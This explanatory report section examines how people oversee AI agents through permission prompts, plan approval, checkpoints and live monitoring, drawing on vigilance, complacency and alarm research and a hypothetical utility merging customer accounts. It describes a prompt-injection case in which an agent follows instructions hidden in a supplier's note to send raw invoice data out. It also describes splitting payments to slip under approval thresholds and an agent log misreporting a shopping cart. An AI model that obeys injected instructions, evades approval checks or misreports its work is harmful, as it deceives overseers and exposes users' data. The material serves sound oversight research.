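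At the utility, such a prompt might read `merge_customers(keep=48213, remove=51907, phone="newest")`, above buttons for "Allow" and "Deny". (The utility and this prompt are invented.) To judge it, the reviewer has to know what the utility authorized the agent to do, exactly what the command would change, and how the command relates to the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional prompts show only part of what the command would change, and nothing about the agent's authorization or earlier steps.

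A reviewer who reads every character of a command may still be unable to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 incident reports, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a standard way to delete old build files and recompile a program. The same request can lead to this command in two project folders, and running it can be harmless in one and destructive in the other.

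Prompts also seldom show how the agent chose its target. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A prompt for that deletion would have shown a valid job name. The Hales' prompt likewise shows two valid account numbers but does not show that the agent matched them on name and address alone.

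### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct measurement of how often people notice a dangerous permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. A software checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

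The margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, because so many people each made one decision. The decline over a session is less certain. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, but each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show each tester the command or how many testers reached 50 prompts. Those who did may have clicked fastest from the start.

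The testers had no code or data of their own at stake. People protecting their own database might look harder, although knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual. More seriously, Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have refused the same share of dangerous ones as these testers did, so the figure doesn't measure how well they could tell a dangerous command from a routine one.

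Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, since the test appeared in the announcement that auto mode, in which software rather than the user judges each action, would become the default. Simon Willison recounts on his weblog that before the figures came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic told a conference audience that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

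No independent team appears to have repeated the test. The nearest comparison is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 belonged to the assigned task and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. Thirty of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

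Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but their job was easier. They read plain descriptions of everyday actions and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long run of routine ones. The utility's reviewers face one wrong repair in 1,000, so their job is more like the testers'.

### What approval rates reveal

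Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. It takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue.

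Let b be the share of proposed actions that are bad, c the reviewer's catch rate, and f the share of sound actions that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate is then

A = 1 − bc − (1 − b)f.

An approval rate alone does not show what share of bad actions reviewers catch. To find that, someone has to know which actions were bad. If 4% of the utility's mergers are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 96% of them, a reviewer who misses half of the errors approves 98%, and one who never reads anything approves 100%. For ordinary repairs, of which one in 1,000 is wrong, the approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the one who never reads differ by a tenth of a percentage point. Faultless reviewers would approve 97% of actions if 3% were bad, but if only 0.1% were bad, the same approval rate would mean that nearly all of the refused actions were sound.

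Claude Code users do refuse other kinds of requests, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A user may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors users catch.

Users' settings give firmer evidence that they want fewer questions. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that amount to nearly the same thing, such as one that lets every Python program run. The share with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had either switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. These habits also affect the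 approval rate, which covers only the requests that users' rules have not already let through.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

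Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, from reading secret files to running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, so a person who checks an agent's output carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for experience with agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey can't establish causes, but it gives little reason to expect that warning reviewers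 about the danger will make them read more closely.

### Asking less often

Turan's simulation, described above, supports sending reviewers fewer prompts to keep them attentive, but only because it assumes that reviewers tire. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a simulation in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The best policy depended on how strong that assumed effect was, and sending fewer prompts helped only if the important ones remained.

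Yan's experiment tested the idea on a second group of participants. A language model approved eight safe actions by itself and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, for them to review. Even with fewer harmless actions to check, they blocked 53.9% of the unrequested ones, slightly less than the group that approved everything by hand. A day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter, so a shorter queue could still help someone who reviews hundreds.

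A third group set standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data), participants chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act. On average they saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group without rules. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the prompts came, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. Yan doesn't establish why, but perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

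Letting the software learn from past approvals is even riskier. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incident reports involved users who had given the agent standing permission to act without prompts.

### Approving a plan and checking partway

Some products ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Plan approval suits the decisions that people seem most ready to make. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they asked for, and 34% mentioned a risky command. Reviewers can often spot a misunderstanding in a plan. A reviewer who reads "merge all accounts with the same name and address" can object that relatives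 share names, which would protect every such family at once. But if the plan reads "merge duplicate accounts in the Mill Lane district", a sensible reviewer will approve it without learning anything about the Hales. No trial among these sources measures how many harmful actions plan approval prevents.

An agent can also stop for confirmation at chosen points along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) work out where those points should be. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Most looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back to the beginning and stepped through the agent's actions until they found the first error. Then they told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven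 of the eight disliked being asked to confirm only at the end.

The model assigns a time to each part of this routine. Suppose that the person has verified everything up to step i, that the agent will next ask at step j, and that it gets each step right with probability p. The chance that the first error is at step m is then p^(m−i−1) × (1 − p). If every step takes the same time, the expected time to finish the task correctly is

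T(i, j) = t_confirm + p^(j−i) × V(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1) × (1 − p) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every possible m from i + 1 to j, and V(k) is the shortest expected time from a verified step k to the end. The first term is the time to answer the prompt. The second covers the case in which every step so far is right, and the sum covers the cases in which one is wrong. Asking later saves on confirmations but leaves more steps to search and redo when something has gone wrong. The program starts from the last step and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint for each position.

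Zhou, Roy and colleagues tested the schedule by having 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Compared with checking only at the end, checking at the scheduled points cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. The schedule cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

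The right number of checks also depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In simulations of a 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end when the agent got 99% right.

At the utility, the model would suit a job whose steps build on each other, such as an import of meter readings. If the agent mistakes litres for cubic metres in the second step, every later step will contain the error, so an early check saves a lot of work. The model fits the daily repairs less well, because a wrong merger doesn't make the next repair wrong. It also measures only time. It would schedule only one check for a very accurate agent, at the end, even if one of the agent's steps sent shut-off warnings that nobody could recall. Zhou, Roy and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions for this reason. The model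 also assumes that people recognise an error at the checkpoint. In the first study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials, even though nearly every trial contained one.

### Stating the consequences

Designers can also improve the prompts themselves. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests.

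| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

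Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last version added no facts, but it put the original instruction at the top, stated in one sentence what the action would cause, and linked that sentence to the events behind it. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the log, but with only 20 people per version, the difference could be due to chance. The interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more.

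The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description, and people who used them refused more sound requests. Of the utility's 300 mergers a day, 12 are wrong. If these rates held there, the last version would stop nine of the wrong mergers instead of five, but it would also hold up 41 sound ones instead of 24. The gain in practice would probably be smaller, since half the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, which gave them good reason to stay alert.

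Two other findings support this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, although they may be more careful people in general. *Shall We Approve?* tested software approvers rather than people. Those that judged a command's text blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts, while those that saw its actual effects allowed fewer dangerous commands and blocked fewer harmless ones. For a merger, the utility could try the command on a copy of its tables and show the reviewer which rows change.

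### Harmless steps that add up

Some actions are dangerous only because of what came before them. In the main example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

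The same could happen at the utility without an attacker. Suppose medical notes must never leave the company. The agent copies customer records, notes included, into a working table to find duplicates. Later it builds a mailing list from that table and asks to send the list to the firm that prints the bills. The firm receives a mailing list every month, so the reviewer sees nothing unusual about this one.

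Hossain and colleagues address this with a monitor that records where every file came from. Any file the agent writes inherits the history of all the files it drew on, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive from them. When the agent asks to send something, the monitor compares that history with the original instruction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did. In a separate test, the monitor recognised 89.2% of 120 violations. Without the record of which file came from which, it recognised 60.0% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%.

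Reviewers who saw the consequence stated approved 22 of 80 requests of this cumulative kind, while those who saw the log approved 29 of 80. When the danger lay in a dependency across several steps, however, each group approved 7 of 30. One sentence may be too short to explain such a dependency.

Amounts can add up in the same way. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split one payment into pieces too small to trigger a prompt always succeeded when the system had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when it had one. The utility would need to limit the total credit that the agent can grant to an account, just as it limits repeated postcode corrections.

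### A better prompt for the Hales

The command at the start of this section could reach the reviewer in this form, in which all the details are again invented:

> **Merge these two customer accounts?**
>
> **Rule for this job:** "Merge accounts only if they belong to the same person."
>
> **Accounts:** 48213 and 51907, both Robert Hale, 14 Mill Lane
>
> **Different:** dates of birth (1951 and 1983); meters (two, both in use); telephone numbers
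>
> **If you merge them:** One bill will cover both meters. Shut-off warnings will go only to the number on 51907. The customer on 48213 has a dialysis machine at home and will no longer receive them.
>
> **Undo:** Easy until Friday's billing run. After that, staff must separate bills and payments by hand.
>
> **Not checked:** Nobody has contacted either customer.
>
> **Merge / Keep separate / Ask the customers / Stop proposing mergers like this**

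A reviewer can now see the problem within seconds, without opening another table. The rule appears in the utility's own words, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing how easily someone can reverse an action. They also recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to reject a whole approach, which is the purpose of the last button. The software should take the facts from the database rather than from the agent, because an agent that has mistaken two people for one will describe them as one. Each fact should link to the record it came from.

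Such a prompt can also mislead reviewers. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could produce automation bias, the habit of following an automated recommendation against the available evidence. They have not yet tested whether reviewers would catch such a summary. Most mergers at the utility are sound, so the line of differences will usually be short or empty, and reviewers may come to read only that line. If the software fails to fetch the dates of birth and the meters for it, the Hales will look like any other duplicate. The prompt should then list both as "not checked" instead of leaving the line blank.

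## Watching a system while it runs

Even when reviewers approve every merger in advance, the utility's agent makes nearly all of its other repairs without asking, about one every two seconds. (The utility and its figures are invented.) The utility has a person on the loop for these repairs, a supervisor with a live list of them, a few charts, and a button that stops the job. The agent makes each repair whether or not anyone reads its entry, so this setup protects customers only if the supervisor is looking at the right time and recognises what is wrong.

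Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, first with radar operators and later with pilots and plant operators. Studies of people watching AI agents are recent and mostly small, so most of the measurements still come from the older experiments.

### Long watches and rare errors

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well radar operators kept up their watch. His two-hour test, published in 1948, used a large blank dial with a pointer that jumped forward about once a second. At irregular moments, around a dozen times in half an hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. Detection fell noticeably after the first half-hour, and radar operators lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency in the same time. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The findings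 led to much shorter shifts.

The supervisor at the utility has a harder job than Mackworth's volunteers did. About one in 150 of the clock's jumps was a double jump, so one came every two or three minutes. At the utility, one repair in 1,000 is wrong, and one of these scrolls past about every 36 minutes. The wrong repairs are also harder to recognize, because a wrong postcode looks like a right one, whereas anyone looking at the dial at the right second could see a double jump.

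Errors are also harder to find when they are rare, even for someone who has just started watching. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures, similar to X-ray images of luggage, for a particular kind of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when only about one in 100 did. A likely reason is that people who seldom find anything give up on each picture sooner.

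As an agent becomes more accurate, a reviewer therefore becomes more likely to miss each remaining error. Suppose the agent improves from 100 wrong repairs in 1,000 to 10, and a reviewer looks at all 1,000 repairs each time. At the miss rates in the experiment, the reviewer would overlook 16 errors before the improvement and three after it. Customers are still better off, but the number of missed errors falls only about fivefold while the agent's errors fall tenfold. The experiment does not show what happens at one error in 1,000.

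Professionals may sustain their attention better than laboratory volunteers. The English radiologists described above kept up their detection rate over long runs of mammograms, although cancers were rare. But they examined every case and had to record a decision on each, while a supervisor on the loop does not have to look at any particular repair.

### Missing the failures of a machine that usually works

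Mackworth's volunteers had only one task and no machine to rely on, whereas a supervisor usually has other work and a system that has handled everything so far. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reproduced the supervisor's situation with a simple flight simulation. Their 24 participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while the computer looked after four gauges.

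Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge drifted from its normal position. Usually the automation detected the fault, turned on a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not fully reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

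For some participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block, but in all 11 later blocks the people with varying reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the automation missed. Their detection rate soon passed 80%, while that of the people with constant reliability stayed low.

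In the last 20 minutes the automation stopped working altogether. The people who were used to constant reliability improved, but they still did not catch up with the others. Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that each repetition of the same experience strengthens that view.

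Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people, who each completed four half-hour sessions. The gap in failure detection between constant and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. Complacency in these experiments depended on having other tasks, since participants who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varying.

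A supervisor at the utility who also answers approval prompts is in the position of the participants with the joystick. One who only watches is closer to Mackworth's volunteers, and may lose concentration after half an hour. Rotating supervisors through short watches would reduce both problems, but would take a reviewer away from the queue.

Gradual errors may be harder to notice than a gauge off its mark. In another experiment in the 1992 report, the computer took over one of three tasks and occasionally made small errors, such as letting the target drift or switching a pump off late. Participants reported 50% of the lapses in the joystick task, 40% in watching the gauges and 25% in managing the fuel, the most complex task. There were only six people per task, and they reported from memory, so the exact percentages mean little.

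All of this automation was also far less reliable than the utility's agent, which gets 99.9% of its repairs right. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that complacency could still limit performance when automation works at least 99% of the time. If so, the agent's supervisor would have even less reason to watch it.

### Complacency and automation bias

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research that followed. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring. Automation bias appears when people use an imperfect decision aid, and it leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice.

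At the utility, a supervisor who ignores a strange batch of postcodes because no warning light came on makes an error of omission. A reviewer who approves merging the two Robert Hales because the agent recommends it, even though both dates of birth are on the screen, makes an error of commission. The reviewer may have read the dates without noticing that they conflict, so moving evidence to the middle of the screen does not guarantee that it will influence the decision.

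Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. Working in a team did not prevent automation bias either. A utility should therefore not expect much from adding a second person to the watch or reminding staff to stay alert.

Their account also explains why the habit strengthens itself. A supervisor who skips a check usually suffers no consequence, because the system was right. The next check then seems less necessary, and the supervisor has less information to correct this impression. Silent errors make the effect stronger, since skipping even a check that mattered may have no visible consequence for months.

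### When looking less often is sensible

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers had called people complacent without saying how often those people should have checked the system. A person with several tasks can't watch everything at once, so it makes sense to check a reliable system less often, even though this means missing some failures. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out the best rate of checking and then show that the person checked less often than that. Moray and Inagaki would call someone who checks more often sceptical, and the extra checking takes time from other work.

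A simple model shows what such a standard could look like. Suppose that one look at the screen takes k minutes, that the agent develops a visible fault λ times an hour on average, and that an unnoticed fault creates h minutes of repair work for every hour it continues. A supervisor who looks every T hours spends k/T minutes per hour on looking. If T is short compared with the time between faults, each fault runs for about T/2 hours before the next look. The total cost in minutes per hour is

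L(T) = k/T + λhT/2,

and it is lowest when

T* = √(2k/(λh)).

Suppose a check takes one minute, a fault starts once in 100 hours, and each hour of a fault creates 200 minutes of repair work. The best interval between checks is then one hour. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the best interval doubles to two hours, so a supervisor who switches from hourly to two-hourly checks is behaving sensibly, but switching to daily checks would be complacent. If the agent's reliability stays at the original level but a fault does 100 times as much damage per hour, the supervisor should check every six minutes. Even the best possible supervisor in this model discovers a fault half an interval late on average, so a late discovery doesn't prove negligence.

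The objection applies with some force to the gauge experiments. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on the other tasks, and the computer corrected any missed fault after ten seconds, so participants could reasonably have decided to glance at the gauges only occasionally.

Parasuraman and Manzey accept that missed failures alone are weak evidence, and point to studies that measured checking directly. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They recorded which readings each person called up before accepting a diagnosis, and found that people checked fewer than they needed to verify it. Those who accepted a wrong diagnosis had tended to check least, and people who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. Recording what people check is a better test of complacency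 than counting missed failures, but it only partly answers Moray and Inagaki, because checking everything is not always the best policy.

The 1992 report gives another reason to doubt that people were simply being rational. Among those whose system had constant reliability, one group had to catch seven failures in every block and the other only two. Rational people would have looked more often in the first group, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The groups were small, so this is only suggestive.

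λ is the hardest number for the utility to supply. After a month without a known fault, the supervisor can't tell whether the agent made no serious errors or nobody noticed them, and looking less often reduces the evidence further. The model also assumes that a look always reveals the fault, which is nearly true for an agent stuck in a loop but false for the Hales' accounts. The utility can use the formula to plan how often someone should look for obvious breakdowns, but it needs other methods to catch errors that look like good repairs.

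### Alarms in control rooms

Control rooms try to spare operators from constant looking by sounding an alarm when something needs a response. This works only if there are few enough alarms for a person to deal with each one. EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999, gives these benchmarks for normal running:

| Average number of alarms per operator | Assessment in EEMUA 191 |
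|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |

ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard, sets similar limits. It treats about 150 alarms a day per operator as very likely acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood.

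On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to the 1997 report of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, a valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel had stuck shut, while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel, eventually reached the pipework leading to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas, and broke out of a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, some hours after the storm had begun. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

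In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every 2.4 seconds. Most had the same high priority, so the few that mattered did not stand out. The screens also showed the plant in separate pieces, with no overview of the process, and the operators dealt with symptoms as they came up. A display that compared the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it could have revealed the problem.

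The utility could easily exceed these limits. If its monitoring software flags just 1% of the sound repairs, the supervisor gets about 400 false alarms a day, which alone is well over ISA-18.2's maximum. People who get mostly false alarms tend to start ignoring alarms or switching them off. To keep to 150 alarms a day, the software can flag only about one repair in 270.

Alarms also tend to arrive together, when the supervisor is least able to handle them. The software should group repeated corrections of one pattern into a single alarm, so that they don't bury a separate warning about telephone numbers. The control-room limits are only a rough guide here, because a plant operator's alarm often takes minutes of work, while some database warnings need only a glance and others need an hour's research.

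### Experienced users interrupt more often

Anthropic, which sells the Claude Code agent, has published the largest body of data on how people supervise running agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

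Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring", which would be evidence against complacency.

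The figures show that some people who stop approving each action still pay attention, but not that they catch more errors this way, because Anthropic did not measure how many errors users missed. Users may interrupt more often because they notice a larger share of the problems or because more problems occur. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who gave up after ten.

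Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead. Suppose each of a newcomer's turns contains five actions and each of an experienced user's contains 20. If the newcomer interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the newcomer interrupts once per 100 actions and the experienced user less than half as often. These action counts are invented, but they show that a user can interrupt a larger share of turns while intervening less in what the agent does.

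Users also often interrupt for reasons other than catching errors. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they gave the agent context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

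Anthropic's internal figures point the other way. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic presents fewer interventions as progress. Both readings may be right, since a better agent needs less correction, while a more attentive user corrects it more often. So we can't judge much about the quality of supervision from how often a supervisor interrupts unless we also know how often the agent needed it.

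The study documents a different kind of supervision but leaves open whether it is better. Anthropic's later test with dangerous commands suggests that approval is a weak safeguard, but no comparable test has measured how many dangerous actions people stop by watching. Auto mode is now the default, so new users may start with less practice in judging single actions than the experienced users in this study had.

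An agent can do part of the watching itself by asking questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, which it might well not do with the Hales. Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

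Anthropic also looked at about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to take part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The true shares are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require approval of every action. It also concedes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test the result before releasing it; the utility has no such test for whether two customers are the same man.

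### Losing track of a running agent

To step in at the right moment, a supervisor needs to know what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness. People who leave a system to itself for a while lose some of this awareness and have to rebuild it before they can act. Long reliance on automation can also weaken the skills they would need to take over.

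In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The screen shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Users can stop the agent and take over at any time. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, each started three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, listing the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and calculating what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

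Excluding runs that ended in technical trouble or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they "happened to be watching the task at the right time".

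In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Similarly, the control system at Milford Haven showed supervisors that a valve was open when it was closed. The utility's screen, like its approval prompts, should therefore draw on the database. Otherwise, a failed or partial command could look finished.

Noticing a problem didn't always lead people to act on it. One participant saw that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust the answer anyway. Another missed some of the agent's work and found it hard to go back. Because the agent was slow, most participants said they would rather do other things while it ran and return later. Parasuraman's participants missed the most failures when they, too, were doing other things while the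 system ran.

The study was exploratory and had no comparison group without live monitoring. Its error counts combine mistakes participants missed with mistakes they noticed but couldn't fix. But it does show that people who knew agents well, and had a live view and a working stop button, still accepted wrong results on small tasks they had just been given.

### Deciding what to display

Showing supervisors everything a system does makes the problem worse. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, cites an experiment in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A supervisor watching live would also have to keep up with changes in the agents' plans.

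Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene in time only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see the relevant actions, and have real control over it. In the agents they studied, developers had put most of their effort into controls such as pause buttons, and less into helping people understand what they saw. Passi and Singh recommend that screens show the few signs that would let a person recognise a failure in time to act, instead of whatever the software can most easily log.

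Their example comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where one task was to classify when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher, Ryo, first looked at a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something went wrong before the sorting began. A second plot showed the speed of a leg, with a line at the threshold between standing and swinging, and shading for the periods when the fly was walking.

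Ryo could check these plots at a glance without reading any code, but they didn't reveal one kind of error. The programming languages Python and MATLAB start counting from zero and one, respectively. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this shifts every label by one video frame. The program still runs without an error, and the plot looks plausible.

The laboratory's team ran agents on prepared tasks and examined the results and logs afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously, so this fieldwork cannot show how many failures such signs would catch in live monitoring. Passi and Singh use the plots to illustrate what a supervisor could look for.

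Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested several displays, also on finished runs. In their second study, 12 people judged whether an agent's answer was correct using a flowchart of its steps, a summary with links to evidence, or a list of requirements and assumptions. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary, and 65% with the list. The comparison is rough because each display came with different questions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart helped people see that a plan was sensible but made it easy to miss mistakes in how the agent carried it out.

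The third study compared the ordinary Magentic-UI display with one that linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, too small a difference to mean much. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the slight gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones.

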